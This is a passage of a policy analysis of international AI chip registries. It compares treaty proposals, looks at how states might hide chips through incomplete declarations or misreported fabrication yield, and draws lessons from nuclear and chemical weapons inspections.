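The draft treaty would have states update their registers at least every 90 days. Based on the earlier figures for GPT-4, 1,500 H100s could do a little over a quarter of a training run of that size in 90 days, and the whole run in about 11 months. Quarterly counts would therefore probably expose the loss before the run was complete, but an annual count might not.

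### Possession as the offence

To convict a smuggler under export controls, American prosecutors generally have to show where the goods went and that the defendant knew what he was doing. In the Super Micro case, they must show that servers delivered in Southeast Asia went on to buyers in China, and that Liaw and Chang intended this.

If the law required every AI chip to be registered, possession of an unregistered chip would be evidence of a violation. An inspector who found 64 unregistered H100s in a warehouse would not need to learn who sold them or where they were going next. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that customs officers seize undeclared hardware on the same basis. Many countries have a roughly similar rule for guns, making it illegal to possess one with its serial number filed off, whatever the owner intends to do with it.

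The registry's chain of custody would also make a holder responsible for registered chips that disappear without a confirmed transfer, even if no one can prove that he sold them. Under export controls, a distributor can say that he sold the chips in good faith and doesn't know what happened next. The registry would therefore give companies a strong reason to check their customers, which they mostly lack today. Shavit extends the same logic to inspections, where refusing to cooperate would itself be a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

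A treaty binds states, so each state would have to write these offences into its own law. For example, the United States passed a statute in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies. States would also have to decide how to treat owners of unregistered chips who are not at fault, such as a university that bought a second-hand server. A grace period for registering old chips would help, as would a legal defence for buyers who checked the registry and relied on it. Without these protections, the law would treat careless record-keeping as smuggling.

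The presumption against unregistered chips makes finding one much more useful to inspectors, but it doesn't make a hundred H100s in a shipping container any easier to find. The presumption is also much weaker if people may lawfully hold some chips without registering them, as most of the proposals would allow.

### How the proposals differ

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes an international chip registry. The report, led by three Cambridge institutes with OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, draws on Shavit and on CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) for the idea of a transfer ledger that auditors could check. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Cheng, 2024), written two months later for the research group Convergence Analysis, examines a registry run by the United States alone.

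| Proposal | Chips covered and threshold | Who reports | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Specialised data-center chips, with a possible exemption for individual buyers while they hold few of them | Each holder from the plant to the final owner, with updates after resale or damage | Last holder answers for missing chips; governments set the penalties |
| Sastry and colleagues | New cutting-edge chips for AI supercomputers, perhaps only certain models or volumes | Makers, sellers and resellers report transfers | Liability for diversion |
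| Convergence Analysis | High-end AI chips, under US law | American chip companies register products; holders worldwide report transfers | Loss of access to American supply chains |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Chips above a performance level that governments would agree | Makers report output and sales; registry records later owners, places and uses | Seizure, fines, and loss of export rights, design software or firmware updates |
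| Scher and colleagues | Any group of chips above 16 H100e | States register groups within 120 days and update every 90 days | Sanctions, and in the last resort action to disrupt a forbidden project |

Many of these differences come from the proposals' aims. Cheng wanted better enforcement of American export controls, so missing an occasional sale would be tolerable. Sastry and colleagues wanted governments to know roughly who has how much computing power. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. They want to prevent even one covert project from succeeding, so their threshold is very low.

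The 16 H100e threshold is based on the size of training runs. The proposal would ban runs above 10^24 operations, roughly a twentieth of what GPT-4 took, and monitor runs above 10^22. By the proposal's estimate, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would take two years to reach 10^24. The chips would cost about $500,000, so few hobbyists would exceed the threshold by accident. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, work together on a task, or have fast enough connections between machines. A building could therefore hold two standard eight-chip H100 servers without exceeding the threshold, but not three.

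Scher and colleagues concede that their threshold is hard to enforce. They think inspectors could easily find sites with 100,000 chips and could probably find sites with 10,000, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. For small sites, governments would depend on sales records, legal duties to report and interviews with technicians.

The threshold also weakens the presumption against unregistered chips. Under the draft treaty, states need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of chips outside registered groups, and according to its notes they don't have to register each one. Scher and colleagues expect few such chips to remain once states have listed the larger groups. Yet someone holding 16 H100s in each of a hundred places would have 1,600, more than the hypothetical country lost. That would break the draft's ban on splitting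 up groups to avoid the rules, but an inspector who found one lot would have to prove its connection to the others, which would again mean investigating intentions, as prosecutors do under export controls.

The draft partly combines registration with on-site monitoring, and a simple fix would be to separate them. States could require registration of every AI chip, including one in a researcher's desktop machine, and keep on-site monitoring for groups of more than 16. Scher and colleagues mention the stricter registration rule as an option. It would add many small holders to the registry, but each would have little to report, and the presumption would then cover even a single smuggled chip.

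### National and allied registries

A government that wanted some of these benefits without a treaty could start with its own companies. Convergence Analysis reported in 2024 that Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market for high-end AI chips, so Washington could register nearly all new chips on sale by dealing with two or three firms. Google and others also design chips, but they mostly keep the hardware and rent out computing time on it.

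Tracking the chips abroad would be much harder. The United States already requires American firms to report transfers of some military goods, but Cheng's report found no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between themselves. Washington could try to require such reports by extending the foreign direct product rule and cutting off companies that refused, though Convergence Analysis expected allies to object to the reach of American power and surveillance. It also noted that a president could order BIS to set up the registry but could not normally fund it without Congress.

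BIS collects some of this information today. Since January 2026, according to IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, exporters selling Nvidia's H200 or equivalent chips to China have had to certify that the number they are selling there is less than half the number of the same model they have sold in the United States since its launch. To certify this honestly, a company needs a running count of its sales by model and country. But neither this count nor the reports on exempt sales under the November 2026 rule track chips after they are sold, which is when most of the known diversions began.

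*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies jointly build a registry. The main producing states (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) already cooperate on export controls to varying degrees. The registry would start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The allies would next add a chain of custody and random audits, then require security features on new chips. Eventually they would refuse advanced chips to any state that did not meet agreed safety standards for AI.

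The threat to withhold chips could also persuade foreign governments to give BIS the help it often lacks. If Malaysia joined the allied scheme to keep its supply, it would have to track chips under its own law. Had it already done so, Company-1's purchases would have appeared in a registry that local inspectors had a reason to check. Belfield argues that the threat would last because chips go out of date quickly, so no country could stockpile enough to do without the next generation.

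An allied registry still could not track chips after they left its member states. If a member lawfully exported chips to a country outside the scheme, the registry would record their departure but have no record of their arrival and no later count. China would probably not join, so the Ascend chips it makes would be missing from the registry. Belfield also warns that large importers without effective rules for advanced AI, such as the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, could resent limits on their access. He adds that critics might call the scheme unfair for dividing states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not, as they have done with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. For a treaty between rivals, an allied registry would mainly be a way to test the tracking system.

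### Cost, privacy and secrecy

The record-keeping should be cheap. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, while American states register well over 200 million vehicles. Belfield cites an estimate that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips are state-of-the-art AI chips. Most AI chips belong to companies that already track expensive equipment.

Waiting for approval would cost more. A $25,000 chip that stays in use for four years would lose about $240 of its value during a 14-day wait, or $2.4 million on an order of 10,000. A seller could avoid most of this loss by giving notice while the chips were still in production, but not when a customer needed an urgent replacement. A chip that passed through three intermediaries might also wait three times. Pre-approved routes for repairs and regular customers would reduce the delay, but smugglers would most want to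 use those routes. The other large expense would be inspection, which would depend on how many chips inspectors have to check.

Sastry and colleagues raise a privacy objection to their own proposal, asking what a corrupt or oppressive government might do with a list of everyone who owns powerful computers, and whether small buyers could be left out. They reply that governments already record border crossings and many payments, including cash payments of more than $10,000 to American businesses, and that states could confine the registry to chips that private individuals rarely own. That is a good answer for a database of cloud companies, but it is weaker if states register every accelerator to make the presumption work, because some owners would then be academics, small firms and hobbyists. An entry with only a serial number, an owner and a country would expose them less than the full record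 that Al Ramiah and colleagues want, which includes declared purposes and locations.

Some also fear that registration would lead to caps on computing power. Convergence Analysis notes that a registry restricts nobody, so it should not slow innovation by itself, but that it would make a later cap on a company's computing power much easier to impose. Al Ramiah and colleagues regard this as a reason to build a registry, but it is an equally good reason for a company that opposes caps to oppose one. Promises about the registry's limited purpose may not reassure such a company.

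Commercial secrecy may be the hardest objection to meet. The register in the draft treaty would list the location, type, quantity and connections of the chips in each group. A competitor could use this data to work out how large a model its rival could train, so it matters a great deal who holds the data. Inspections could also expose trade secrets. Belfield recalls that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for this reason. He would limit visits to the largest sites and to randomly chosen chips or racks. Shavit suggests that a company could send selected servers, with their storage removed, to a neutral site so that no inspector entered its building.

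Neither solution fits a military data center well, since the number of chips there may be secret. Scher and colleagues would let such sites use more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. A state planning a covert program could then try to have its site classed as sensitive.

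## Chips already in circulation when registration begins

The simplest way for a state to keep chips out of a registry would be to omit them from its first declaration. The accounting equation would never reveal the omission. A country that owned 110,000 chips and declared 100,000 could balance its accounts every year while running the other 10,000 at a site inspectors had no reason to visit.

Most discussion of black-market chips concerns flows, such as the number that smugglers move each year or that a secret plant might make, so chips already in circulation are easy to overlook. A registry would act on both flows, but by itself it would do nothing about chips already in someone's possession, most of which their owners bought lawfully. A government that bought 10,000 H100s in 2024 could hold unregistered chips without smuggling any, by leaving them out of its declaration.

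The treaty proposals also give the problem little attention. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals and found that most concern chips already under monitoring. They treat the search for hidden chips as a task for when a state joins, since no new chips could reach hidden sites afterward if production tracking worked. But they expect this search to be the first task to fail as the computing power needed for a violation falls.

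Undeclared chips wear out, typically within three to six years according to Epoch AI, but a covert program could complete a training run of GPT-4's size in a few months.

### Who owns the existing chips

Using data from Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Chinese customers own about 1.12 million, and smaller companies and unknown owners hold 3.36 million.

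Koopmanschap and Barten describe these figures as numbers of chips, but they are almost certainly H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100e. The traced share also matches Epoch AI's figures for seven American companies. The five hyperscalers own 71 percent of the total, or about 14.3 million H100e, while the cloud company CoreWeave has about 850,000 and Elon Musk's xAI about 550,000. A registry would record physical devices, and their number is different.

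These chips were also "traced" only by estimate, not by matching serial numbers to buildings. Nvidia has said that its largest customers account for about half of its data-center revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how that half divides among them. Epoch AI combined these estimates with the companies' capital spending and adjusted the shares by a percentage point or two where they did not fit. This method is sensible for comparing Google with Microsoft but very coarse for a registry, because 1 percent of the world total is about 200,000 H100e, enough for 38 simultaneous training runs of GPT-4's size.

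Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the 3.36 million H100e held by "other" owners. Dozens of neoclouds may own most of them. Some belong to government-backed projects, which overlap heavily with the neoclouds. Nvidia says these projects are mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Tesla has reported 120,000 H100e. The category probably also includes smuggled chips, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers got their supply from server makers and smaller cloud companies, not from the seven large owners. At Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of the category.

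In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from its "other" owners category. The error, since corrected, had inflated both that category and the world total by about 1 million H100e. Later that month Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its data as a separate item.

The ownership figures stop at the end of 2025, and the stock has grown much since then. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Josh You, 2026) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, about 60 percent of all computing power ever sold is less than a year old, and the total would reach roughly 50 million H100e by the end of 2026. Google's chips alone added 2 million H100e in the third quarter, according to You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.

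Each year of delay would leave a registry with far more chips to trace, though most would have recent invoices. Once the registry was running, any chips a state had kept out of it would soon be a tiny share of the world's stock, but they would still be enough for a training run of the same size.

### Building the baseline

A registry could start from chipmakers' sales records, with each company handing over the serial number, model, shipping date and first buyer of every chip it had shipped. That buyer is often a server maker, which would have to name its own customer, and so on down to the current holder. Owners would separately declare what they have, and officials would compare the two lists.

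Suppose makers shipped 1,000,000 chips of one model, owners declare 960,000, and recyclers have receipts for 15,000. The other 25,000 are unaccounted for, but each has a serial number linked to its last recorded buyer. Perhaps 18,000 went to a cloud company that failed and whose creditors auctioned the servers, so investigators can trace them through the auction. If the other 7,000 went to a distributor that closed a month after delivery, smuggling is the more likely explanation for those.

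Chips scrapped before the registry existed would be harder to account for, because nobody issued destruction certificates then and an owner could claim to have thrown away chips it had hidden. Public estimates would not help much. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips, and its Nvidia figures begin in 2022, although Nvidia started shipping the A100 in June 2020. Officials might accept a recycler's receipt for a worn-out A100 but ask much harder questions about a missing B200, which few owners would have had reason to scrap.

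Registration also has to account for chips on their way to a customer. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI essay, estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 but that only about 16 million were operating, assuming a delay of one quarter between sale and use. The other 4 million would have been in warehouses, assembly plants and unfinished data centers. Nvidia also held $21 billion of inventory, which Epoch AI leaves out of its ownership totals. Everyone in the chain would have to declare their stock as of the same day, or a server maker and its customer could each say that the other had a shipment.

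Officials would then need a way to check the makers themselves. They could use Epoch AI's method, which estimates a company's chip sales by dividing its published revenue from AI chips by their average price. Nvidia's chief executive has said that the company sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation (mainly the B200 and B300) outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Epoch AI raised some of its Hopper prices partly in light of Nvidia's disclosure, so the Hopper comparison is not an independent test. The Blackwell estimate is about 15 percent, or 460,000 chips, too low. A check this rough would catch a maker that left out a third of its output but could easily miss one that left out a twentieth. Epoch AI also uses customs and production data to estimate where chips are, which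 could show whether a country had imported far more than it declared.

Many holders of smuggled chips would not register them without some protection. Owning the chips breaks no Chinese law, but an honest declaration would include serial numbers, which American prosecutors could use to trace whoever diverted the chips. An amnesty would let holders register by a deadline without penalty. For it to work, the US government would have to promise not to use the declarations against the sellers and accept the presence in China of chips that its export controls were supposed to keep out.

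Smugglers who expect an amnesty could rush to bring in more chips before it ends. Governments could limit the rush by accepting only chips that left the factory before the amnesty was announced, which the makers' records would show, though dealers could still smuggle older chips in the meantime. A state with a covert program would ignore the offer, but every dealer, university or start-up that accepted it would shorten the list of missing chips, and investigators could concentrate on the rest.

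Scher and colleagues propose that police and intelligence agencies look for chips already in circulation by combining supply-chain records, electricity data, informants and challenge inspections, which are visits to suspicious sites that a state has not declared. They also urge governments to start mapping the world's chips now, before any treaty exists.

### How large a hidden facility has to be

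Knowing who owns a chip is much easier than knowing where it is. Epoch AI used building permits, company documents and satellite images to search for large data centers, and had located about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power when Koopmanschap and Barten wrote. The search covered only the largest sites, so a broader effort would find more.

Cooling equipment is the best clue in overhead images. A site with 10,000 H100e needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but must remove about 10 megawatts of heat. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd. Smaller sites use ordinary cooling equipment. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment of sites that nobody is trying to hide, with running times based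 on the earlier figures for GPT-4.

| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment | One run of GPT-4's size | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | About 50 days | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | About 17 months | Hard |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners, as on 43 percent of US commercial buildings | Nearly 14 years | No distinctive outward sign |

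Electricity records are of limited help in finding unregistered chips. A data center draws nearly the same power day and night, but so do smelters, chip plants and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some using up to 500 megawatts. Inspectors would also need the local utility's help, and a state could avoid its grid by generating the power on site.

The 10-megawatt threshold is based on a single open-source study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. In that study, researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier to find data centers in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The real limit could therefore be anywhere between about 3 and 10 megawatts. A site with 5,300 H100s, enough for a GPT-4-sized run, would draw about 5 megawatts, which falls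 within that range. Intelligence agencies may also be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

Deliberate concealment makes all of this much less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100e would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000. Their only upper limit on the size of a hidden site comes from the ownership count. Investigators could probably trace much of the 4.5 million remainder, which would leave about a million H100e unexplained. That limit is weak because it exceeds the size of the largest known data center, which had about 760,000 H100e in May 2026.

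The analysis also concerns facilities that are running. A warehouse full of boxed servers uses no power for computing and needs no cooling towers, so a state could store undeclared chips through the first inspections and switch them on a year later. Finding them would require an informant who knew about them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect informants to be less useful for small sites, which employ fewer people.

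### Three opening declarations

Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have faced the same problem, and three cases show how they discovered that a state's first declaration was incomplete.

South Africa joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and soon gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, a list of its nuclear material. The list included highly enriched uranium but did not mention that the country had used it to make bombs. Inspectors compared the list with years of operating records from the enrichment plants and could not account for some of the uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the treaty.

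The government then let inspectors visit the weapons sites and question the people who had worked there. It had destroyed the bomb designs but kept the production records, and the IAEA eventually concluded that the plants' likely output was consistent with the declared stock. South Africa had already given up its weapons, so it had little to lose by helping.

North Korea declared in May 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces in the laboratory and measured the americium in the samples. Separation removes americium from plutonium, and the americium then builds up again at a known rate, so inspectors can use the amount present to date the separation. The samples indicated several operations in different years. American satellite photographs also showed two places where North Korea appeared to be hiding waste.

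In February 1993, the IAEA asked to inspect both places. North Korea refused and in March announced that it would leave the treaty. Inspectors had shown that the declaration was false, but they never established how much plutonium was missing, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International teams had removed all of them by June 2014. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, set up a team to check the declaration. At some sites the team found traces of nerve agents that Syria had not declared, and officials gave accounts that conflicted with the documents. Syria amended its declaration more than fifteen times without closing the gaps. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the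 government for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, nearly three years after the last declared chemicals left the country.

The OPCW got much better access only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government promised to cooperate. As in South Africa, the missing information came from a government that no longer wanted to hide it, and in 2025 the OPCW said there might be more than a hundred sites to examine.

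These cases cannot show how often inspectors succeed, because there may be false declarations that nobody has caught. They do show that inspectors relied heavily on physical traces, such as those on laboratory surfaces, which can reveal years later what someone did there. Chips leave no such traces, so a hall from which someone has removed 1,000 servers looks like any other empty hall. Inspectors would have to depend on invoices, electricity bills and maintenance logs, much as they used the operating records in South Africa.

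Inspectors could check a state's declared chip imports against Nvidia's sales records, which the importing state cannot alter. The IAEA had no such records from a foreign supplier for North Korea's plutonium. A state that makes its own chips would control the production records itself.

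## Chips made outside the declared production record

A state with its own chip industry could keep adding to a hidden stock after joining a registry, either by building a secret plant or by making more chips at a known plant than it reported. Under-reporting would be much cheaper, since the buildings, machines and staff already exist.

Comparing a plant's registry entries with its output logs, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, would not catch a company that falsified both. Inspectors would also need to work out how many chips the plant could have made, using records the plant does not control.

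### Misreported yield at a known plant

The output of a chip plant follows from three numbers:

working dies = wafers started × dies per wafer × yield

Inspectors could establish fairly well how many wafers a plant processes and how many dies each wafer holds. Suppliers know how many blank wafers they delivered, and each wafer passes through the lithography machines many times, so instruments on the machines could count them. The number of dies per wafer depends on the size of the die. A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds about 60 of the largest dies that today's machines can print, which measure about 850 square millimetres. Yield, the share of dies that work, is harder to check because it depends on how many defects the process leaves, which changes as the plant gains experience.

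Suppose a small production line starts 1,000 wafers a month, with 60 dies on each. Every finished chip needs one die and six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The true yield is 70 percent, but the company reports 67 percent.

| One year's production | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Dies printed | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| Yield | 67% | 70% |
| Working dies | 482,400 | 504,000 |
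| Failed dies | 237,600 | 216,000 |
| Memory stacks needed | 2,894,400 | 3,024,000 |

The three missing points amount to 21,600 undeclared chips a year. If each were as powerful as an H100, they could do four training runs of GPT-4's size at once. A single point would amount to 7,200 chips, enough for one run.

A three-point gap in yield would not look suspicious. If defects fall on a wafer at random, the share of dies without defects is e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. A yield of 70 percent on these dies implies 0.042 defects per square centimetre, and 67 percent implies 0.047. Inspectors could look at smaller chips from the same line, but a phone chip of one square centimetre would have a yield of 95.9 percent at the lower defect rate and 95.4 percent at the higher one, and ordinary variation could easily hide that difference.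 Chipmakers also switch off the faulty parts of some dies and sell them as cheaper models, so whether a die counts as failed is partly a commercial decision.

The memory makers' delivery records would expose this fraud, because they would show 3,024,000 stacks delivered while the declared chips account for only 2,894,400. The packaging company would have to explain the other 129,600, about 4 percent of deliveries. It could claim to have ruined them during packaging, where some loss is normal, so inspectors would have to insist on seeing the ruined packages. They could also ask for the rejected dies, because the plant claims to have scrapped 21,600 more than it did.

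Packaging capacity is another limit. If the declared packaging lines could finish only 490,000 chips a year, they could turn at most 7,600 of the hidden dies into accelerators. The rest would need a packaging line that inspectors did not know about.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes physical checks that would support this accounting. Inspectors could put instruments on the chipmaking machines or their power supply, monitor the plant's purchases of materials, and permanently watch its exits. American and Soviet inspectors did something similar at each other's missile plants under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

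A company could also put undeclared machines in a declared plant, and it can be hard to tell where a plant ends. SemiAnalysis describes two buildings run by Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker, that are joined by a bridge with an automatic overhead track for carrying wafers. They work as one plant, but the US government had put only one on its Entity List. Inspectors who watched the exits of one building would miss any wafers that left through the other. Baker proposes that inspectors compare the whole site with its design plans to find hidden rooms, and search it for unlisted machines.

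### What a secret plant would need

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that covert plants cannot make frontier AI chips today, and the equipment alone makes this plausible. The most advanced plants depend on ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which are about the size of a bus. A plant can instead use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expose each layer several times, as SMIC does, but this is slower, more expensive and more prone to error. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chips.

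A secret wafer plant would produce only dies. The state would also need a hidden packaging line and fast memory, and it would have to smuggle in the memory or make it at another hidden plant. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* lists less tangible requirements, including experienced engineers and a great deal of money. The Chinese government has spent tens of billions of dollars subsidising its chip industry through a single national fund.

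New leading-edge plants commonly cost more than $10 billion and take years to build. They need very large clean rooms, steady deliveries of specialised chemicals and a lot of electricity. A small plant for a covert program would cost less, but not in proportion to its output, because it would still need nearly every type of machine that a large one has. Scher and Thiergart conclude that building a covert chip supply chain "appears very difficult".

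In December 2025 Semafor summarised a Reuters investigation which found that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine. Former ASML engineers had worked on it under false names, using parts from older ASML machines. China had kept an important chipmaking project out of public view until it had a prototype, which is a reason for some caution. But a laboratory prototype is much easier to hide than a working plant, and this one had not yet made any usable chips.

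Intelligence agencies, rather than international inspectors, might be the ones to find a secret chip plant. Baker looked at four states where the IAEA investigated undeclared nuclear sites. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies, while in Iraq it had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. A registry's inspectors would probably also depend on tips, and they would need the right to visit a suspicious site at short notice.

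Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret plants to become more feasible as the computing power needed for a violation falls, because a smaller and simpler plant would be enough. They add that such a plant would still be larger and easier to find than the data center it supplied.

### China's production in 2026

China is a good test of the claim about covert plants, because it has spent years openly trying to make advanced AI chips. Huawei's strongest chip in 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the peak speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100 equivalents Epoch expects from Nvidia.

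If a government can achieve only this with its full industry, a secret plant elsewhere is very unlikely to match Nvidia. Koopmanschap and Barten's claim therefore holds for frontier chips. But a covert program could use worse chips, and on paper about 10,600 Ascend 950s would match the 5,300 H100s in the GPT-4 example.

SMIC would need only a tiny share of its capacity to make the silicon for 10,600 chips. Each Ascend 950 contains two dies of about 400 square millimetres, and a wafer has room for about 140 of them. Even if only one die in ten worked, 1,500 wafers would be enough. SemiAnalysis forecasts that SMIC will be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, so 1,500 wafers would take less than a day.

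The real number of chips needed would probably be higher, because the Ascend's software is less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site. Still, a covert program that needed five times as many chips would use less than four days of SMIC's capacity.

Outside estimates of that capacity differ. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites sources who told Nikkei that China was making fewer than 20,000 such wafers, apparently per month. The government reportedly wants 100,000 within one to two years and another 500,000 by 2030. Some of the difference may come from comparing installed capacity with actual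 output, or from different definitions of "advanced".

Estimates of finished chips are no more precise. Epoch AI collected estimates of Huawei's 2025 Ascend production that ranged from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis). The department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, but many of Huawei's dies that year came from TSMC. Epoch AI favors the higher estimate, which is more detailed. If the department counted all Ascend chips, two well-informed sources disagreed by a factor of four.

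Analysts also disagree about whether SMIC can make large AI chips economically. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) reported that a Huawei phone processor showed SMIC's newest process working, but expected yields to be too low for data-center chips. Huawei has partly avoided the problem by using smaller dies in its 950 chip than in the earlier 910C, which had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. At a hypothetical rate of one defect per five square centimetres, 26 percent of the 910C's dies would work, compared with 45 percent of the 950's. Epoch AI believes that the first version of the 950 was already in mass production in early 2026. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) treats smaller dies and better packaging as a possible way around the export controls.

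### The memory in Huawei's chips

Memory limits Huawei's output more than dies do. Epoch AI arrived at its figure of 1.5 million chips by estimating how much memory Huawei could get from each source. An inspector would use the same reasoning.

| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
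| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Half of these chips would not appear in any record of HBM. The 950PR seems to use memory closer to the kind in phones, so an inspector would have to pick out the stacks or modules meant for AI chips from a much larger trade in similar memory. In exchange, Huawei accepted a chip that moves data to and from memory at half the rate of the 910C. Huawei designed the 950PR for one stage of running finished models rather than for training, but a covert program could still use such chips for training, less efficiently.

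China's supply of its own HBM is growing from a low base. By August 2026, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's leading memory maker, had begun making small quantities of an advanced type called HBM3E, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In October, CXMT was planning to start production with yields of only 20 to 30 percent, according to Hess (2026) in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*. Memory is only a rough guide to Huawei's output, because CXMT would get 50 percent more of it from the same number of wafers at a 30 percent yield than at 20 percent.

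Epoch AI expects Huawei's output from Chinese HBM alone to reach about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, it calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. Export controls can keep China far behind the United States, but under-reporting would still be harmful, because omitting one percent of Huawei's estimated 2026 output would hide 8,800 H100e.

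### When one government controls all the records

In the invented example, the memory makers exposed the fraud because they had no reason to join it. The records for an Nvidia accelerator are also spread among companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. To go undetected, a false yield figure would have to match the records of companies that answer to other governments.

Huawei's chip output is becoming harder to check against foreign records. Many of its chips in 2025 used dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, so those companies' sales records could have helped establish an upper limit on its output. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. Future Ascend chips will rely more on the Chinese suppliers SMIC and CXMT. The Chinese government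 could tell both suppliers and Huawei to report matching false numbers, which a comparison of their records would not detect.

Export controls slowed Huawei down, but they also gave China a strong reason to make its own dies and memory instead of relying on foreign suppliers, whose records a registry would use. Huawei is also building its own plants, according to SemiAnalysis, so inspectors would have to keep up with a growing list of sites.

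Public accounts would help in some cases. Cambricon, a publicly listed Chinese AI chip designer, reported 127,673 units made and 117,436 sold in its 2025 annual report. An inspector could ask to see the remaining 10,237. Epoch AI also checked its estimate of Cambricon's 2024 sales against the share of revenue from Cambricon's largest customer, and the two agreed closely. For Huawei, Epoch AI has to rely on outside analysts.

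Shared production lines also make undeclared AI chips harder to detect. Huawei is taking 43 percent of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 and Cambricon 11 percent, according to the Chinese news site TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%* ("Huawei 43%, Cambricon 11%"), and fifteen AI chip companies compete for space on the lines. Huawei also makes phone processors, so a plant could report AI wafers as phone wafers without changing its total. An inspector would have to examine the wafers to detect the switch.

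### Inspections, equipment tracking and production halts

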